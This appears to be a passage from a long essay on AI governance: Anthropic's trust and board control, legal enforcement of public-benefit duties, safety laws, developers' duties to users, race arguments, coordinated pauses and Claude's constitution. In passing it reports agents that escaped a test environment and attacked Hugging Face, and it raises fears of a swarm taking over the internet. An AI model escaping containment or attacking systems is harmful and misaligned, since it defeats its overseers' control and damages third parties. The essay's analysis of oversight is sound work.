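Two bodies share control of Anthropic. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has five trustees with no financial interest in the company, and their task is to help keep it to its purpose. Founder LLC is a separate company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, the trust generally elects and removes the "Class T" directors, who make up a majority of the board. Founder LLC has 50.1% of the votes on other matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

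| Seats | Who elects them | Who held or was due to hold them in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Four Class T directors | The trust | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, with one seat vacant |
| Three other directors | Founder LLC and public shareholders | Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei and a third director still to be named |

The names in the first row come from loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, and those in the second from The Straits Times.

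The founders' 50.1% lets them fill three of the board's seven seats but not a majority, because their special share carries no vote on the trust's four seats. Each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so four founders who agree can outvote all public shareholders combined.

Press accounts disagree about how the trust's fourth director is chosen. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports without qualification that the trust elects four of the seven directors. According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a rewritten news report, the trust directly elects only three and nominates a fourth. Appointing or removing that fourth director requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will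 probably control.

The two accounts can both be true. The filing gives the trust a majority of the seats, and its word "generally" allows for a condition on one of them. Daniela Amodei sits on the nominating committee, as The Standard reports. Suppose the trustees wanted a new majority to stop a release. They could replace three directors at once, but if the condition applies, they would need the committee's agreement to replace the fourth. The founders could not put their own candidate in that seat, but they might be able to block the trust's.

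One of the trust's board seats was empty, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by others. Under the rules before the share sale, loops notes, the chief executive broke ties on the board, so Amodei had the deciding vote.

### What the trust can and cannot do

The trust doesn't run the company and cannot dismiss its chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. It would have to appoint directors willing to do so. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) says the trust can stop company decisions. The trust's share has no vote on matters that go to stockholders generally, so it would stop a decision mainly through the directors it elects. Anthropic says the trust also advises the board and management.

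How secure these powers are depends on a trust agreement that Anthropic had not published by October 2026, according to loops. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an early description of the trust, calls it a "purpose trust", which trustees manage to achieve a purpose and not for particular beneficiaries. Humanity therefore has no claim under it that a court could hear. The company can enforce the agreement, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. A large enough majority of stockholders could amend the trust without the trustees' consent.

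*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay from before the share sale, concluded that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The objection was strong at the time, but the founders' new share may have changed the position. If its votes count towards the majority needed to weaken the trust, outside investors can reach at most 49.9% and would need the founders' support. The founders now have more influence over the trust's survival than anyone else. The trust is therefore better placed to resist Amazon or Google than to resist the seven founders, whom it is partly meant to check.

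The trustees come closer than the founders to the strict standard in *Keech*. Anthropic says it designed the trust to insulate the trustees from any financial interest in the company. Each founder had a holding worth about $20 billion at the offer price of $83 a share, counting some options and stock awards. The founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, which would still leave each of them about $4 billion. The rule in *Keech* would forbid this conflict of interest even if the founders care more about the mission than the money.

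The arrangement also has to outlast the people in it. The founders' extra votes begin to lapse once two or fewer of them, or their successors, remain. After that, the board will split into three groups serving three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover. If the trust's share passes to someone not committed to the mission, the directors must still follow the public benefit provisions, according to The Standard.

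### Who can enforce the public purpose

Only stockholders can sue a public benefit corporation's directors for neglecting its purpose. They must own at least 2% of the stock or $2 million worth of it, though several can combine their holdings to qualify. At Anthropic's offer price, $2 million bought about 24,100 shares, which a pension fund or a group of campaigners could afford.

Winning would be much harder. Anthropic told investors that its directors are protected from liability if they make informed and disinterested decisions that consider all three interests. Delaware law requires a report on the public purpose at least every two years but no independent audit, and courts have decided few cases. Under that law, directors also owe no duty to someone merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit. The directors must weigh the interests of the hospital with the vulnerable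 software, but in Hohfeld's terms the hospital has no claim that they do so.

Experts quoted in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* think Anthropic's structure gives it wide leeway to judge its own success. The political scientist Sarah Kreps expects the real test to come when pursuing the public benefit becomes costly.

The structure does give directors a freedom they would otherwise lack. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor, gives the example of Twitter, whose directors had to accept Elon Musk's very high offer even if they thought he would run the site badly. Earlier in 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that a public benefit corporation does not have to get the highest reasonable price when it is for sale. Anthropic's board could therefore turn down a rich buyer it considered reckless, though it is much less clear that the law would require it to.

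People outside the company have to rely on other areas of law. A coalition of advocacy groups has sued Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm, according to *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026). If courts accept such claims, outsiders will have legal recourse that neither company's governing documents give them.

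### The promise to pause

Anthropic also accepted a duty that directly concerned alteration. Its self-imposed Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor reported that under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

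Competition explains the change. If a competitor is a month behind, a pause delays the dangerous capability by only a month and may let a less careful company develop it first. But the exception applies when developers are racing most closely, which is when each is most tempted to neglect safety. If three developers with equally good models all adopt the exception, each can cite the others as evidence that it has no significant lead, so none has to pause.

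On the day of the share sale, Amodei made a promise without that exception. He said Anthropic would pace its training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He had already called on the whole industry to slow down. The promise is broader than the written policy, and it constrains Anthropic because breaking it in public would embarrass a company that sells itself as careful. Pettit counts the prospect of disgrace as a form of protection. But Anthropic wrote both the policy and the promise, and it can change them without asking the people they protect.

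### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would take about 116 days to reach that total. As with the thresholds for large platforms, most companies can know in advance whether they meet this one. A developer can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the European Commission can designate models below the threshold as systemic-risk models.

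The developer of such a model must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks it creates for the Union. It must also protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission enforces these duties, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Most of the duties only require care, but the Commission can also stop an alteration by ordering the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

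New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold, and puts its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and must report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but private citizens cannot sue under the Act. The original bill would also have forbidden the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version dropped that ban, so developers must prepare for catastrophic risks but still decide for themselves whether to release a model.

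Such penalties are small for companies of this size. The Tech Portal reported that Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or roughly $1 million every eight minutes. The duty to publish a plan may matter more, because outsiders can compare the plan with what the company does.

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. An honest auditor could find problems that a company had missed, but the accord gives the auditor no legal power to make the company fix them.

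| Duty | Who is owed it | Who can enforce it | Does it limit alteration? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2018 charter | Humanity | Nobody in court | Only if OpenAI chooses to follow it |
| OpenAI's rule on safety decisions | The company, for the sake of its mission | The Foundation, and the two attorneys general through their conditions | Yes, the safety committee can halt a release |
| Anthropic's public purpose | The company and its stockholders | Stockholders with enough shares, and the trust by replacing directors | No, it requires directors to balance interests |
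| Anthropic's scaling policy | Nobody in law | Anthropic | Only where its own exception doesn't apply |
| EU AI Act | The public in the EU | The European Commission | Mostly requires care, but the Commission can withdraw a model |
| RAISE Act | The public, through the state of New York | The attorney general | No, it requires plans and reports |
| White House accord | Nobody in law | Nobody in court | No, it asks for controls and audits |

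The two laws would probably have done little for Hugging Face in July. The AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so it may not cover an evaluation of an unreleased model. New York's reporting duty had not taken effect, and a break-in that injured nobody may not be an incident it covers. The laws fit a decision like the one about Mythos Preview better, since a developer that plans to sell such a model in Europe has to assess its risks first. Even then, the developer does not have to consult the hospital, whereas an upstream state would have to consult its neighbours before building a dam.

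## What AI developers may change and what they owe the world

Someone who uses an AI assistant every day depends on a company that can change the assistant overnight. A hospital that has never dealt with the company may have more to lose from its models, but the user's claim on the company is easier to explain because the company invited the user to rely on it.

### What a developer owes its users

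In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026), the philosopher Benjamin Lange argues that the developer of an assistant is a fiduciary for its long-term users. The developer controls how the assistant behaves, what it remembers and when it intervenes. Users cannot inspect these choices, and they rely on the assistant more as they confide in it and build their work around it. Lange concludes that the developer owes these users four duties.

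| Duty | What it requires | Example of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Not putting its own interests above the user's | Training the assistant to flatter people because flattered people keep their subscriptions |
| Care | Finding out about harm that users cannot see for themselves | Never checking whether months of conversation feed some users' delusions |
| Candour | Telling users what they need to know, including about changes | Changing an artificial companion's personality without notice |
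| Good faith | Using its control only for purposes that users signed up for | Overriding people's settings because it thinks it knows what is good for them |

A developer can breach its duty of loyalty without hurting anyone, just as a trustee does wrong by investing the fund in a venture she profits from, even if the venture succeeds. Lange wants developers to remove such conflicts of interest, or at least shield their decisions from them, and to stop the activity if they can do neither. Shielding is difficult here because, while a financial adviser's commission is separate from her advice, an assistant may be trained to increase how long people keep using it.

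Good faith is the most direct limit on changing an assistant. Suppose a developer decides that people would be better off if its assistant disagreed with them more often. It announces the change, explains its reasons and expects to lose money. Lange still calls this a breach, because people who had set up the assistant to work in a certain way never agreed to the developer's view of what is good for them. In his view, a developer may design a new assistant much as it likes, but may not impose the new design on people who signed up for an old one. It may still make changes to obey the law, prevent abuse or protect third parties, provided this is its real reason.

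This rule is hard to apply. If the old assistant's flattery is slowly distorting people's view of themselves, the duty of care may require the same change that good faith seemed to forbid. The developer judges which case applies, so Lange suggests having reviewers with no commercial interest check its judgment. He also suggests leaving the choice to users where possible, for example through a setting.

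Lange argues that a developer becomes a fiduciary by undertaking to act for the user. Power over users does not create these duties by itself, since an employer has a great deal of power over a worker's livelihood without being her fiduciary. The developer makes the undertaking through design, because an assistant that sounds attentive and concerned invites trust. The Supreme Court of Canada looked for a similar undertaking in the bookkeeper's case and found none. Lange adds that a disclaimer in the terms of service does not normally cancel such an undertaking.

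Lange's argument gives users a claim on developers that even someone who denies that power creates duties could accept. But it doesn't extend to the hospital, because no developer undertook to look after it. He limits the argument to users and takes no position on what developers owe society.

In 2016, the American legal scholar Jack Balkin had made a broader proposal, that the law should treat online companies that hold personal data as "information fiduciaries". He thought a search engine or social network should have a duty similar to a doctor's duty not to use a patient's secrets against the patient. Khan and Pozen objected in 2019 that this duty would conflict with the companies' profits, that nobody could enforce such loyalty for so many people, and that the fiduciary label might displace stronger measures. Lange replies that the duties he proposes apply to fewer services and should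 add to regulation and competition policy, not replace them. That answers the last objection, but the conflict with profits remains, since developers of assistants also profit from keeping their users.

### What could ground a duty to everyone else

OpenAI's charter promises a fiduciary duty to humanity, which is an undertaking to everybody. But Lange's test also requires the other party to reasonably rely on the undertaking, and the hospital is unlikely to have relied on the charter when it planned its computer security.

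The ordinary duty of care is a better basis. A driver owes it to pedestrians she has never met, because she can foresee that careless driving might injure them. Amodei accepts this duty for AI companies. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes him as writing that companies should be responsible for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, and that obeying AI regulations should not protect them from liability.

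A developer's duty to take care covers accidents, such as the breach of Hugging Face, but not changes the developer makes carefully and on purpose. A model that works exactly as intended may put translators out of work or alter how children learn to write. The translators have no more claim against the developer for outcompeting them than a baker has against a neighbour who sells better bread. But when a change affects nearly everyone, people may reasonably want a say in it as well as protection from accidents, and the developer then has to defend the change itself.

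### The case for going ahead

Developers argue that AI will do so much good that not building it would be wrong, and seldom claim that they may change the world as they please. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and that "Not building the technology deprives humanity of benefits". His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that OpenAI said in November 2026, "We believe it is imperative to continue building smarter AI", citing faster scientific discovery, new businesses, treatments for diseases and better defences against cyberattacks.

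Others appeal to the freedom to innovate. The signatories of an open letter quoted by the programmer Simon Willison defend "a long tradition of learning from, building upon, and improving existing technologies". This argument is persuasive when a student or a small company improves a published program, because others can ignore the result. It is much weaker when a model could endanger people who never use it, just as the freedom to study chemistry does not extend to making explosives in a block of flats.

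Delaying AI means losing some of its benefits, but the loss is limited. Suppose AI's benefits would be equally large in each of the next hundred years, and a catastrophe at the start would prevent all of them. A year's delay gives up one year of benefits, so it is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of catastrophe by about one percentage point. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could "greatly reduce the risk", which on these assumptions would easily justify the wait.

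The calculation understates the case for delay, because it ignores everything else people would lose in a catastrophe. But it also adds together gains and losses that fall on different people. Someone who dies of a curable disease during that year gets nothing from the safer future. Amodei's estimate is also a judgment, because nobody can measure the probabilities well.

### The objection that nobody agreed

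In a Daily Maverick column, Steven Boykey Sidley quotes Tristan Harris, a critic of the technology industry, as saying that "basically six people are determining the future for eight billion people without their consent". Harris also says that leading developers privately put the chance of human extinction at 20%, but he names none of them, so this is weak evidence of what they believe. His objection to the lack of consent would still apply if the chance were 1%.

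AI could kill people, and nobody can compensate the dead. People also cannot avoid this risk by refusing to use AI. A developer can reply that the railways did not have everyone's consent either, but coach owners lost only money, which someone could have repaid. These differences don't give every person a veto, but they do support a fair procedure and a higher standard of proof. Sidley wants a public vote, though he admits that he doesn't know what question to put to voters.

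The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would stay until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely and controllably, and strong public support. AI Safety Newsletter reported more than 50,000 signatories. Because both conditions must hold, scientists could not lift the ban by themselves, even if they were right about safety. The statement does not specify who would measure public support, how much is enough or which countries count.

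The Future of Life Institute also commissioned a poll of 2,000 American adults, in which 64% thought that developers should either wait until they had proved superhuman AI safe and controllable or never build it, while 5% supported fast, unregulated development. In spring 2025, Gallup asked about 3,100 American adults which of two priorities the government should choose. About 80% chose maintaining rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% chose developing AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer such rules.

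Gallup's question doesn't mention rival countries or delayed cures, and respondents give up nothing by telling a pollster that someone else should wait for proof. Americans are also only about 4% of the world's people. The polls therefore don't show that the public would accept the downsides of a ban. But they are evidence against any claim that people have tacitly agreed to a race.

### The claim that a rival will build it anyway

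A developer may accept all this and still say that holding back would be pointless because a rival would build the same model. Sharma and Monalisa point out in The Indian Express that each company can then consider itself responsible while the race as a whole remains irresponsible.

Suppose four companies could each build a dangerous model, and each thinks there is a 90% chance that at least one of the others will. If one company stops, the chance that somebody builds the model falls only from 100% to 90%. All four could go ahead because of this calculation, even though the model would not exist if they all stopped. Unlike a chance of rain, the 90% depends on what the companies themselves decide, and they are all reasoning in the same way.

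If the three rivals decide independently, each has to be only 54% likely to go ahead for this figure to hold. One company's restraint makes more difference once others have committed to restraint too.

| Rivals already committed to stopping | Chance that somebody builds the model if this company stops too | How much this company lowers the chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 10 points |
| One | 78% | 22 points |
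| Two | 54% | 46 points |
| All three | 0% | 100 points |

Real companies watch one another, so their decisions aren't independent. One company's restraint might encourage the others to stop or tempt them to take its customers. Stopping alone can still matter, even if it lowers the chance that the model gets built by only 10 percentage points. If the model had a 10% chance of killing a million people, building it would kill 100,000 people on average, and the company that stopped would save an average of 10,000 lives.

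A better version of the argument is that a careful company makes the whole industry safer by taking part. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top". He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic, and he says those companies then take more interest in it. In the four-company example, suppose the model has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it is built without the careful company. If that company stays out, there is still a 90% chance that somebody builds the model, so the overall risk is 9%. Taking part is safer only if the careful company's example brings the overall risk below 9%.

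Whether Anthropic passes this test is uncertain. Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026) reports that Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment to independent evaluators on the day Amodei announced it, which suggests that setting an example has some influence. But Amodei concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field. thezvi objects that Anthropic draws its competitors into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to be safe, and that by Amodei's own account it could set an example from second place.

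An AI company can be justified in continuing if its rivals won't stop, particularly if a more reckless company would take its place, but that doesn't excuse carelessness with its own models, such as testing them in an environment that fails to contain them. A company that continues because of its rivals should also want to remove that reason, so it owes the rest of the world a serious effort to reach joint limits, and it should accept them if its rivals do.

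An AI developer should say in advance whether it would stop development if everyone else did. Thezvi reports that the writer Scott Alexander has asked Amodei for such an answer. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and gives three reasons, of which only the first depends on what rivals do: authoritarian states might build AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes it can be built safely.

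### Proposals for joint limits

Competitors that agree to hold back their products risk breaking antitrust law, because cartels also work by limiting what their members sell. The risk is serious enough that lawyers have begun to advise on it, including Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026) in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*.

The idea of joint limits predates the current debate. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett proposed in *Coordinated pausing* that a developer whose model failed a test for dangerous capabilities should pause related work, and that other developers should then pause too. Each developer would resume only after taking adequate precautions. This would reduce the competitive disadvantage of caution, because the company that found the danger would not fall behind.

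In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that companies might soon automate AI research, and that the resulting systems could improve faster than people could understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed for a deliberate slowdown, but did not ask for a pause. One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

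Two months later Amodei called for a slowdown itself. He gave two reasons. AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what a badly behaved swarm could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. His plan had three steps:

- Each leading company gives independent evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
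- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
- Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone. The evaluators also matter for the other two, because a company is more likely to slow down if it can find out whether its competitors have.

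### Objections from both sides

Some people who support preparing for a slowdown still worry about its downsides. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, write that slower progress could delay new cures and abundant robotic labour. They recommend measures the government would have little reason to regret if the danger proves exaggerated. Danny Sawyer, a Google employee who signed the July statement, called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and potentially more harmful than helpful, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. He signed because he thought a plan was better than a panicked response to a crisis.

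A more hostile objection concerns who would gain power. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains that Amodei's plan does nothing to restrain the officials who could shut a model down, and that established companies would write the rules to keep others out (Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026)). The first complaint raises the same problem Pettit had with a state strong enough to check everyone else, and courts and elections partly answer it. The second gives some reason to suspect Anthropic's motives, since the company had just raised $81.3 billion from its share sale (UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026)) and can easily afford to comply. But Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which include few newcomers.

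Other critics think the plan is too weak. Common Dreams reports that the statistician Will Fithian wants companies to immediately stop training new frontier models while the United States negotiates with China. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist. An agreement among American companies would not last long if China did not join. Amodei himself says that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

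The Toda Peace Institute objects to giving democracies the lead. It argues that the states most exposed to biological and cyber risks should have a central role in setting the standards, under an authority that extends beyond any one coalition. This would probably be slower than Amodei's plan, but it gives more weight to the consent objection, because most of the people at risk live outside the countries he would start with.

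### What has followed

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, at what it calls a "real competitive cost" (NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026)). Both companies published new plans within hours of each other on 30 November.

Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model from November to January, and said it would wait longer if its security and safety work was not good enough by then. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no incident prompted the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (Mynavi News, 2026) explains that the 14-day wait gives human researchers time to study the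 new model. It adds that smaller research projects have continued during the training delay.

| | Anthropic's plan | OpenAI's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Form | A federal law, with states mostly free to go further | Standards that developers share |
| Main limit | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help build its successor | Limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, which can rise over time |
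| Who checks | Government agencies or approved third parties, and evaluators inside each company | Not specified |
| If a developer falls short | The authorities can block training or release | Not specified |

Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* identifies gaps in OpenAI's plan. OpenAI proposes to set its thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies, and outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's figures. OpenAI's leaders also say that developers alone should not decide how far AI may exceed people, according to Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026). Yet their plan relies on an agreement among developers and gives governments no specific role.

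Anthropic's voluntary wait is between a sixth and a quarter as long as the one it wants the law to require. The difference fits the argument about rivals, since a company can accept a longer wait when its competitors must wait too. But the voluntary wait shows that competition never prevented Anthropic from doing something alone. The evaluators have had less success so far. According to thezvi, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given them the full access it promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Not every competitor has slowed down. Freedom Bunker counts four new frontier models from Google between mid-October and 18 November.

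### What Anthropic asks of Claude

As developers give AI systems more control over computers, money and research, how those systems treat what others depend on begins to matter. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, a long document that sets out how the model should think and behave. The company uses it in training Claude.

The constitution describes Claude as a newcomer to the world with an unusual capacity to create and destroy. It says Claude should use its power with restraint, be a good steward where people have put it in charge, and turn down power it should not have. Claude should also respect what it inherits and cannot replace, including the natural world, and take care not to break or remake these things casually. Like Cohen's conservatism, this allows improvements but treats the loss of existing things as a reason against a change.

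Pettit would also want people to be able to remove such a steward. The constitution partly meets this concern by asking Claude to cooperate with people who oversee its power and can take it away. It also tells Claude to refuse to help anyone gain power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks.

Training a model on a constitution does not guarantee that the model will follow it. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic has had incidents like the one at Hugging Face, though less severe. The company can also revise the constitution on its own, as it can its scaling policy.

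Anthropic admits in the constitution that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. It cites competition as part of its reason for going ahead anyway. Amodei has since proposed a law that would let a public authority stop Anthropic from training or releasing a model, which is something like the oversight Anthropic asks Claude to accept.
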